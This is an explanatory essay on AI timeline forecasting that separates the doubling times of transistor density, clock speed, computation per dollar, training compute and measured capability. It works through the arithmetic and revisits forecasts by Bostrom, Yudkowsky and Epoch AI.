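# Which quantity is doubling in AI timeline arguments

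## Doubling times and the steps from transistors to trained models

A doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. Many forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level depend on one. The forecaster estimates how much more of some quantity AI needs, looks up how fast that quantity doubles, and calculates a date. The best-known doubling time in computing is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up processors) that fit on a chip doubles every two years. In popular usage, this has become "computing power doubles every two years", and people often apply the two years to AI, as if AI improved at that pace.

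Transistors on a chip, computing power and the abilities of an AI system are separate quantities with separate growth rates, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to give them the same doubling time. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moore's law to mean that "processor speed doubles every eighteen months" and used it to date the arrival of a supercomputer as powerful as the human brain. He conceded in a note that the law was originally about transistors per unit of area, and proposed restating it as computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. The argument therefore uses one doubling time for four quantities: transistor density, processor speed, computing power per dollar, and the total speed of the largest machine anyone has built. Bostrom's defense was that density and speed had so far moved together, which was reasonable in 1998. He made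 the same concession in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* and still extrapolated.

More recent versions use a faster rate. In a May speech Satya Nadella (2024), Microsoft's chief executive, put Moore's law at 15 to 18 months and said that AI's scaling laws (the regular relations between a model's performance and the amount of computation and data it gets) now had things "doubling every six months". In November Nadella (2024) repeated the comparison but said that "performance" was doubling. In the headline of *Microsoft Ignite*, Computer Weekly's article on the second speech, this became AI "capabilities". The six-month figure probably came from published estimates of the doubling time for training computation, which are close to it.

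### The arithmetic

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over each equal period, while linear growth adds the same amount. Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account paying 1% interest takes about 70 years to double, according to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The same post puts the growth of computing power at 60% a year, or one doubling every 18 months. At that rate, computing power increases roughly ten-billion-fold in 50 years.

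If a quantity doubles every T months, a year holds 12/T doublings, and the yearly growth factor is

2^(12/T).

The wait until the quantity reaches some target is the number of doublings still to go, multiplied by the length of each:

wait = log2(target ÷ present level) × T.

The log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from one, so log2(8) is 3.

Suppose AI needs a thousand times more of some quantity than it has today. That is about ten doublings, which multiply a quantity by 1,024. They take 20 years if the quantity doubles every 24 months, but 4.3 years if it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives 5.2 months as the current doubling time for the computation used to train leading language models.

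| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year | Wait for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.15 | 19.9 years |
| 18 months | 1.59× | 0.20 | 14.9 years |
| 12 months | 2.00× | 0.30 | 10.0 years |
| 6 months | 4.00× | 0.60 | 5.0 years |
| 5.2 months | 4.95× | 0.69 | 4.3 years |

The doubling time usually matters more than the target, which enters the formula only through its logarithm. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, and Bostrom had two estimates for the brain, 10^14 and 10^17, which are about 6 and 16 doublings away. For the higher estimate, the formula gives 2014 with a 12-month doubling time and 2022 with an 18-month one (Bostrom's own dates, 2015 and 2024, are slightly later). The choice between these two popular readings of Moore's law therefore moves the date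 by eight years. As Bostrom points out, a tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's power would add only three to five years.

### Six quantities in a chain

Most of the quantities in AI forecasting count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that have a fractional part. FLOP is an amount, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, is a speed, just as miles are a distance and miles per hour a speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) uses FLOPS for operations per second, while *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses FLOPs, with a small s, for the total in a training run.

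Ten thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. A company that bought twice as many of the same chips and ran them for twice as long would get four times the FLOP, even though the chips were no faster.

Between the transistor and the finished model there are several such places where something new comes in.

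| Quantity | What it measures | What enters at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per unit area of a chip | Smaller features |
| Chip speed | FLOP/s of one chip | Chip area, clock speed (cycles per second), design, number format |
| Price-performance | Computation per dollar, after inflation | Chip prices |
| Training compute | Total FLOP used to train one model | Number of chips, length of the run, share of rated speed achieved |
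| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date | Better methods and data |
| Measured capability | Scores, or the length of task a model can complete | How strongly results respond to effective compute |

For a long time, transistor density, speed and computation per dollar rose together because, as Kressel explains in an account for the OECD, shrinking a transistor made it cheaper and let it switch faster. Training compute grew at a similar pace before 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every 20 months, close enough to Moore's law that confusing the two rates would have made little difference.

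A later quantity can grow much faster than an earlier one because the steps multiply. When quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) has a compact case. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. The growth rate of compute is therefore the growth rate of N plus that of D, and the constant 6 drops out, since it shifts the line without tilting it. In terms of doubling times, the reciprocals add:

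1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …

If parameters and data each double every 12 months, compute doubles every 6.

Epoch AI has measured the factors behind training compute, using the models that ranked in the top ten for it, from 2018 on. The speed of the hardware grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. As doubling times these are 24, 16 and 20 months, none of them startling. Their product doubles every 6.4 months. The popular two years turns out to be correct here, for one factor out of three. (Epoch AI's direct estimate for training compute is a little faster, 4.17-fold a year or 5.8 months. The two differ because many models lack a figure for one factor or another, and the difference is not statistically significant.)

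Logarithms also show each factor's share of the growth. On those medians, faster chips account for about 27%, more chips for 41% and longer training for 33%. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading systems to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, the doubling time would rise from 6.4 months to 9.6. That figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast, because companies could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

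Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. *Trends in AI* has training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold, close to the dashboard's 5-fold for training compute. The match is looser than it looks, since the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. Combining this breakdown with the earlier one would count faster chips twice, because performance per dollar already includes them.

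Effective compute adds one more factor in the same way, at least if better methods multiply the value of compute. But a model with twice the effective compute need not be twice as good at anything, so the relation between compute and capability has to come from data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The study uses two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family differ in training compute while the training methods stay nearly constant. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some leveling off at the top.

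If such a line has slope β, the time horizon's doubling time is compute's doubling time divided by β. If compute doubles every 6 months, the horizon doubles every 12 months with a slope of 0.5 and every 3 months with a slope of 2. Improving methods would make the horizon grow faster than this.

Some measures of capability have no constant doubling time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks models' general ability, has risen at the frontier by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. This growth is linear, so each doubling of the score would take twice as long as the last. The claim that "capabilities double every six months" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the scale. It is worse to skip all the steps between chip components and intelligence. Fortune (2017) reported a speech in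 which SoftBank's Masayoshi Son predicted that the "brain cells" in chips would outnumber human neurons in 2018, then described a 30-year vision of computers with an IQ of 10,000. The number of components and IQ are at opposite ends of the table, and each step between them needs its own rate.

### Fitting a growth rate

To estimate a doubling time, researchers list models with their release dates and estimated training compute, take the logarithm of each compute figure, and fit a straight line to the points. Exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic axis, which Gordon Moore also used for his original graph in 1965. Dividing 3.61 by the line's slope, in orders of magnitude per year, gives the doubling time in months. For example, a slope of 0.7 gives 5.2 months.

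Rounding at this stage can change the doubling time by a surprising amount. For the years before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 21.3 months in their table of results, roughly 20 in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. Rounding the slope to 0.2 before converting it gives 18 months, which may explain the figure in the conclusion.

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws a random sample of models from the list, allowing repeats, fits the line again, and does this many times to see how much the slope varies. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 4-fold to 6-fold a year with 90% confidence. At those rates, closing a thousandfold gap takes between 3.9 and 5.0 years. With a 24-month doubling time it would take about 20 years, which is 15 years beyond the top of that range, so using the wrong quantity causes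 a far larger error here than noise in the right one.

However, the bootstrap accounts only for chance in which models are on the list, not for the decisions the researchers made before fitting, which can matter as much.

The estimated growth rate depends on the start date. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A trend line that starts in 2023 averages these two rates and matches neither period. A later start date leaves fewer data points, which makes the estimate less certain. Epoch AI's analysis of training compute, with data up to May 2024, finds that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. From February 2022 the estimate is 4.4-fold, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8. A thousandfold increase would take 17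 years at the low end of that interval and less than three at the high end. When Epoch AI let the trend line for notable models change slope once, at whatever date fitted best, the interval for growth after the change ran from 3.9-fold a year to more than 100,000-fold.

The doubling time also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had historical importance, or saw wide use, among other criteria. In its analysis of training compute, it defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. From 2010, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year for frontier models (doubling every 5.0 months) and 4.1-fold for notable models (every 5.9 months). Epoch AI's earlier definition of the frontier, models well above the average compute of their two-year window, gives 3.7-fold on the same data (every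 6.4 months). Using the top five or top twenty instead of the top ten hardly changes the result, but including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, lowers the frontier's growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

Training compute grew fastest for notable language models, at 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Epoch AI explains that these models started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Since then, training compute for the ten largest has grown about 5-fold a year. Anyone who extrapolated the 9.5-fold rate would be projecting a catch-up that had already finished.

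The slope also depends on the unit, and a FLOP does not represent a fixed amount of work. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but each counts as one operation, and AI developers have moved much of their work to shorter formats. A series built from each chip's highest advertised speed therefore reflects both better chips and easier operations, and rises faster than a series that uses the same format throughout.

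## Transistor density and clock speed

Moore's law started as an observation about the cheapest way to make a chip. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. So at any given time, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the trend line went through just five data points.

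The original law is therefore about components per chip. Bostrom's note describes it as a law about transistors per unit of area, but a bigger chip also holds more components at the same density. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. The doubling times below follow from these factors.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doubling time |
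|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 44 months |
| Finer lines | 32 | 38 months |
| Cleverer design, which wasted less of the surface | about 100 | 29 months |
| All three: components per chip | about 65,000 | 12 months |

Moore thought cleverness could increase the count by at most another factor of four. Without it, larger chips and finer lines would double the count every 21 months, close to the two years he forecast for the end of the decade. (Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* attributes the revision to a shift from memory chips to processors, but Moore's paper attributes it to the limit on cleverness.) The two-year figure therefore combines density with chip size. Larger chips accounted for nearly half of the forecast growth, and finer lines alone would have doubled density only every 38 months.

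The 18-month version comes from David House, another Intel executive. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, House reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years, chip performance would double every 18 months with no increase in power, because the transistors would also get faster. Moore never formally agreed, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reports that he insisted he had never said 18 months. Since reciprocals of doubling times add, and 1/18 − 1/24 = 1/72, House's figure requires transistor speed to double every 72 months. If transistors stopped getting faster, performance would double only every 24 months, even if the number of transistors kept doubling on schedule.

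### Count, density and cost per transistor

People disagree about whether Moore's law still holds. Fortune (2024) called it "no longer valid" in the strict sense, because the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* maintains that the pace continues, and defines the law as a doubling of the count every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Constantin argues in *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay on what the end of Moore's law would mean for AI, that the count has kept up but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011.

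How fast transistor counts double depends on what one means by a chip. Nvidia's V100, an AI processor announced in 2017, has 21 billion transistors, and its B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion. That is a doubling every 25 months, close to the rate Moore forecast. But the B200 consists of two chips joined in one package, each with 104 billion transistors, and the count per chip doubled only every 36 months. Joining chips gets around a limit on area. Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip-technology company MonolithIC 3D, points out that leading processors have grown to the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

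Density is harder to follow, partly because of how manufacturers name their processes. A "7-nanometer" process once would have had features of about that length, but *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that most critical features of a 7-nanometer transistor are considerably larger. It gives a density of about 100 million transistors per square millimeter for that generation, which entered production in 2018. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought its 2-nanometer process into production in late 2025. For that generation, All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates of 313 million for TSMC, 238 million for Intel and 231 million for Samsung, so TSMC's density is a third higher than Samsung's under the same name. Going from 100 to 313 million in about seven and a half years means doubling roughly every four and a half years, though such estimates depend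 heavily on the mix of circuits that the analyst assumes.

It also applies only to logic, the circuits that calculate. The fast memory a processor needs on the same chip, called SRAM, has almost stopped shrinking. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that one version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process kept the memory cell at 0.021 square micrometers, the same size as in the 5-nanometer process, and that another version shrank it by 5%. TSMC's *Memory*, a list of its research papers, also gives 0.021 square micrometers for the 2-nanometer process.

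| Step between TSMC processes | Gain in density | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 1.6 to 1.7 times, for chips as a whole | Unchanged or 5% smaller |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | More than 1.15 times, for chips as a whole | Unchanged, but better layout fits 1.1 times as much memory into an area |
| 2 nm to A14, due in 2028 | More than 1.2 times, for logic | No published figure |

WikiChip Fuse describes a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in memory. Moving it from a 5-nanometer to a 3-nanometer process cuts its area from 56 to 44 square millimeters. Only the logic shrinks, so memory's share of the area rises from 22.5% to nearly 30%. The more memory a design has, the less it gains from a new process, which is a drawback for AI chips that rely on a lot of memory.

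Even logic density looks set to grow slowly. TSMC promises a gain of a little over 20% between late 2025 and 2028. At exactly 20%, density would take 8 to 12 years to double, depending on when in 2028 production starts. TSMC (2026) has since announced the A13 process, which saves 6% of the area of A14.

Cost per transistor is the most disputed of the three quantities, because manufacturers do not publish their prices. Or-Bach reports that Google's Milind Shah told a conference in 2023 that transistor cost had "stalled at 28 nm" (a process from about 2011) and stayed flat since. Or-Bach has a stake in this claim, having made it in 2014 and running a company that develops an alternative to shrinking transistors. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questioned whether the claim could be right. McLellan (2016), in *Moore's Law at 50*, reports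 a remark by Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM that every graph of rising costs went back to a single report by the consultancy IBS, which had modeled the costs instead of observing them. Constantin's chart, seven years later, also comes from IBS. Yeric also showed that the cost trend depends on production volume. When the cost of design and masks was spread over 100 million units, transistors kept getting cheaper, but at 300,000 units the curve was much flatter.

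Reported prices for wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, allow a rough check on whether transistors have become cheaper. TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000* puts a 28-nanometer wafer at roughly $3,000 in 2014, and TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives the price of a 2-nanometer wafer in its title. A wafer therefore costs ten times as much, so a transistor is cheaper only if density has risen more than tenfold. Logic density has risen by more than that, since WikiChip Fuse's example implies about 29 million logic transistors per square millimeter at 16 nanometers, which makes 313 million at 2 nanometers an 11-fold gain, and 28-nanometer chips were less dense than 16-nanometer ones. Logic transistors have therefore become cheaper, but by far less than the roughly 45-fold drop that halving every two years would have produced. Memory has become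 more expensive. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometer wafer costs twice as much as a 5-nanometer one, and the memory cell is the same size on both, so each cell costs nearly twice as much.

Even for the latest step, it is unclear whether the cost per transistor rose or fell. TrendForce relays two accounts that both give a price of about $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer but give different prices for a 3-nanometer wafer. If a 3-nanometer wafer costs $20,000, the price rose 50% for 15% more density, so each transistor costs 30% more. If it costs $25,000 to $27,000, the change in cost per transistor ranges from a 4% rise to a 3% fall.

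Intel's position is defensible if a package of several chips counts as one chip and "minimal rise in cost" is read generously. Fortune's position holds for single chips, and would hold more strongly for density. The claim that costs stalled in 2011 fits on-chip memory better than logic. A forecaster who needs a doubling time for cheap computation can't get it from any of these claims, because chips also improve in ways unrelated to transistor size.

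### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1965 Moore also remarked that smaller structures can run faster "for the same power per unit area". Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for this in 1974, and engineers call the result Dennard scaling. It follows from the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

P = C × V² × f

C is capacitance, the charge the transistor and its wiring hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock speed, or frequency.

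Suppose a new process shrinks every length by a factor of 1.4 and lowers the voltage by the same factor.

1. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of what it was, because it is proportional to length.
2. V² falls to 0.5.
3. The transistor has less charge to move over a shorter distance, so it can switch 1.4 times as often.
4. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, which is about 0.5.
5. The area per transistor has also halved, so power per unit of area is unchanged.

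The manufacturer gets twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, for the same heat output. Computer users benefited from these gains for about three decades, and House's 18-month figure relied on them.

It ended because of the voltage. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and it switches quickly only if the supply is well above the threshold, so the two have to come down together. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. As Pan, in *Scaling and Economics*, a University of Texas lecture, explains, the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In a conventional transistor with the sharpest cut-off that physics allows at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Chips wasted more and more power while doing nothing, and by the mid-2000s manufacturers had largely stopped lowering the voltage, at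 around one volt. (Constantin attributes the plateau to gates that are a single molecule wide. What had become a few atoms thick was the insulating layer under the gate, and current leaked through that as well.)

With the voltage fixed, step 2 no longer applies. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, in half the area, so every new process would double the heat from each square millimeter. Patrick Gelsinger of Intel had anticipated this and told a conference in 2001 that "business as usual will not work in the future". According to Pan's slides, Intel's stock fell 8% the next day. Designers kept adding transistors but stopped raising the frequency.

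Clock speed growth slowed sharply after 2004. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, an average of one doubling every 32 months. In 2024 Intel sold a desktop processor that peaks at 6.2 gigahertz, a rate of one doubling every 27 years. At the earlier rate, that processor would have run at more than 500 gigahertz.

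Single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor executes one sequence of instructions, slowed more gradually because designers still found ways to complete more instructions per cycle. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture, it grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% in the few years after that. The doubling time rose from about 20 months to about 20 years. Newer designs have since raised growth above 3.5% a year, but not back to 52%.

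Transistors still get a little faster. TSMC advertises its 2-nanometer process as either 15% faster than the previous one or using 30% less power. Under Dennard scaling, customers did not have to choose between speed and power savings. Wires also limit speed gains. The industry's roadmap (IRDS, 2016) projected a speed gain of 22% per generation for circuits without long wires, but only 9% for circuits with dense wiring. At 9%, speed takes eight generations to double.

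### Why neural-network training kept gaining

After 2004, manufacturers used their extra transistors to put more processing units on each chip. Whether this makes a program faster depends on how much of its work can run at the same time. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, then N processors speed up the whole by

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N),

a formula known as Amdahl's law. If 5% is sequential, a thousand processors give a speedup of just under 20, and a million give no more than 20. Much ordinary software is worse than this, which is why a new laptop with twice the cores rarely feels twice as fast.

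Training a neural network is unusually easy to split into parts that run in parallel, because most of it is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, and no entry depends on another. With enough hardware, all the products could be computed in one step and added in pairs in 12 more, for a total of 13 sequential steps. A chip with many slow multipliers therefore outperforms a chip with a few fast ones. Developers can also give each chip different training examples and combine the results.

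Graphics processors suited this work because they already had thousands of simple units. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its H100 of 2022, peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose 47-fold, while the clock rose by about a quarter, to less than 2 gigahertz. An AI forecast based on clock speed would have missed nearly all of that gain in speed.

Clock speed affects only one factor in training compute, the peak speed of each processor. According to Constantin, training runs achieve 30% to 75% of that peak. The share tends to fall as the number of processors grows, because they spend more time exchanging data. Fetching data from memory also takes time. Constantin reports that over 20 years, peak memory bandwidth rose 30-fold, doubling every 49 months, while processor speed rose 90,000-fold, doubling every 15 months.

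Constantin used this gap to derive a scenario in which training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, a world of "GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and training compute kept growing several-fold a year. The scenario treated the bandwidth of a single memory device as a limit on the whole training run, but each added processor has its own memory. Stacked memory and better software also helped. Constantin had listed both as possible ways around the limit, including FlashAttention, a method that tripled GPT-2's training speed by accessing memory less often. The scenario borrowed a rate that was too slow, whereas the usual error, which Bostrom made, is to borrow one that is too fast for some of the quantities in the argument.

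Some parts of training have to happen in order, so buying more chips does little to speed them up. Each update to the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Developers can use more examples per update, but beyond a certain number the extra examples barely improve it. The layers of a network also run one after another. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which matters more now that developers train them on long tasks, because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can grade it.

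### Doubling speed and the machine researcher

The difference between more computation and faster computation decides the fate of an early argument for a sudden takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the founders of AI alignment research, made it in the 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing-list post by the economist, quotes a version of it. Human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every two years. At some point, which this version puts at around 2035, computers match humans and start doing the research. They need two years for the next doubling. But now they think twice as fast, so the following two years' worth of work takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

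2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power is infinite. A later version, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes, has 2021 as the starting date.

The series shrinks like this only if each doubling makes the researcher think faster, and doubling the number of transistors doesn't do that by itself. If an AI had matched a human researcher in 2004 and depended on clock speed alone, it would have been thinking roughly 1.6 times as fast by 2024, whereas in the argument it reaches twice the speed in two years.

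Eugene Leitl (1996) had objected on the same mailing list in November 1996, almost two years before Hanson. He denied that computer power was doubling every two years, claimed that it was already in "the saturation zone", and expected the next jump to come from massively parallel machines. He was too early about saturation, since Intel's clock speeds rose about 19-fold in the following eight years, but he was right that later growth would come from parallel machines.

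A defender of the argument can accept that clock speeds have plateaued and point to parallel hardware. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or a larger and perhaps better one. They can also make a single model faster by splitting each layer across several chips, until communication between the chips takes up the time saved. Current language models write many times faster than people do, on chips that run at under 2 gigahertz. So the plateau doesn't limit machines to human speed, but their speed won't keep doubling on a schedule just because transistor counts do.

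How well can extra copies stand in for extra speed? Suppose that each doubling of hardware doubles the number of AI researchers, and that this divides the time to the next doubling by 2^λ. If λ is 1, two researchers are as good as one who thinks twice as fast, and the series still ends after 4 years. The general formula is

total = 2 ÷ (1 − 2^(−λ)) years,

which gives 6.8 years for a λ of 0.5, and 30 years for 0.1. At zero, the doubling time stays at two years forever. Hanson's objection suggests a low value. Over the previous half century, Hanson argued, doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on hardware, though the post admits to having no figures and asks readers for some. The record is also compatible with a higher λ if the problems became harder as fast as the workforce grew, but that would slow the machines down as well.

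Damien Sullivan (1998) added that computers had been helping to design their successors for years, yet growth had stayed exponential rather than exploding. Yudkowsky came to a similar view about computers as tools. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future and rejects the idea that chips would then double every 1.8 months. That doesn't settle what would happen if computers replaced the human researchers.

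Yudkowsky (1998) answered Hanson on the same day, calling the passage an illustration of positive feedback and conceding that endless 18-month doublings were "not justified". He rested the real case on better minds and new technologies such as nanotechnology, and treated doubling speeds as the least one should expect. But even as a minimum, the series requires every part of the research to speed up. Factories take months to turn a finished design into working chips, and thinking faster does not shorten that. If manufacturing takes 6 of the 24 months behind each doubling, the other 18 can shrink to 9, then 4.5, then almost nothing, and a doubling still takes 6 months. Computing power would then quadruple every year, with no date at which it becomes infinite.

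## Computation per dollar

Price-performance measures how much computation a given budget will buy. Analysts usually state it in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. Multiplying this by the number of seconds the hardware will run gives FLOP per dollar, which is more useful for estimating the cost of a training run. Denser transistors, better designs, and lower prices all raise price-performance, so its doubling time need not match that of transistor density.

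### Faster chips without denser transistors

Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold increase, over about ten years, in the top speed of a single one of its processors at running neural networks. The company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down this gain in a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 40% |
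| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometers | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% |

Shorter numbers contributed most. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, more than neural networks usually need, and 8 bits are enough for many calculations. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number's length, so a number a quarter as long needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Specialized circuits were the second factor. A processor often uses more energy to fetch and decode an instruction than to do the arithmetic. Nvidia's newer chips multiply whole blocks of numbers with each instruction, which spreads that energy over many calculations.

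The factor of two for skipping zeros applies only if the developer first sets half of the network's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern. Most training runs don't do this, so their gain is closer to 500-fold. Improvements in the manufacturing process, the part closest to Moore's law, would alone have doubled speed only every seven and a half years.

Designers can specialize chips further when the market is large and the work is uniform. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 essay on forecasting AI hardware, gives the example of Bitcoin mining, which repeats one calculation so often that custom chips beat general processors by orders of magnitude. AI workloads vary more, which limits how far designers can specialize. Larger chips can also reduce costs, since a buyer needs fewer packages, boards and network links for the same number of transistors.

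Prices can also fall after the technology stops improving, because manufacturers then sell each design for longer and spread its development cost over more units. According to the essay, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast reached a 144-fold gain in computation per dollar over about 20 years by multiplying a 3-fold gain from transistors, a 6-fold gain from chip design and an 8-fold gain from lower costs.

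Price-performance can also stall for reasons unrelated to transistors. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 57% in fiscal 2023 to 75% in fiscal 2025. If a chip's production cost stayed constant, that change alone would multiply its price by 1.7 and cancel more than a year of progress at the current rate. Regulation can have the same effect. Nvidia slowed its H20 chip to comply with US export rules on China, and in Epoch AI's data the H20 delivers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

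Memory is another obstacle because both its capacity and its bandwidth lag behind processor speed. A 2023 analysis that Longterm Wiki reproduces found that the memory capacity of AI processors doubled every 4 years, while their speed doubled every 2.3 years.

### Computation per unit of energy

Koomey's law concerns energy rather than money. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 19 months since 1946. Koomey later put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years, a slowdown that fits the end of Dennard scaling.

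Energy efficiency and price-performance are different measures, though they can rise at similar rates. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 (2025) costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 (2016) in 2025 dollars and is roughly 200 times as fast, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much computation. The GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, against 250 for the slower version of the P100, so it does about 36 times as much computation per unit of energy. The similarity between these two gains is a coincidence. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a GB300 continuously for four years costs about $3,900, less than a tenth of the roughly $42,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for the chip. Efficiency therefore has little effect on the cost of a computation, but it matters much more to a company that wants to fit more computing into a fixed supply of power.

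### The historical rate

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compiles data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. It measures performance as the number of times per second a device can complete a standard set of tasks, scaled so that hand calculation equals 1. The tasks are addition for the earliest devices and a suite of benchmark programs for later ones. Cost includes the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, and operating expenses. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with a sharp break in the trend around 1944.

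Nordhaus reports that the cost of a computation declined by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so after 1980 the computation a dollar buys grew by a factor of e^0.64, or 1.9, each year. The doubling time is ln(2) ÷ 0.64 years, which is 13 months. For the earlier period it is 22 months. The rates are easy to misread as ordinary percentages, in which case the 64% decline would imply a yearly factor of 2.8 and a doubling time of 8 months.

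In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil compared 49 well-known machines and argued that speed per dollar was a better measure than transistor counts. According to the essay, calculations per second per $1,000 doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

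Growth is less smooth in Nordhaus's larger dataset. It slowed to 22% a year in the 1970s, a doubling time of more than three years, before speeding up again around 1985. The fast growth of the 1990s could therefore have been another temporary swing rather than part of a permanent acceleration, and later data favor that reading. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* puts growth in the 1980s and 1990s at a factor of ten every four years. Grace (2017), also of AI Impacts, found that a factor of ten was then taking about twelve years. That estimate rests on the theoretical speeds of graphics processors and a collection of benchmark results. Grace called the data "a real mess" and the conclusion tentative, since errors that are negligible in a trend over ten orders of magnitude can be larger than a few years of progress.

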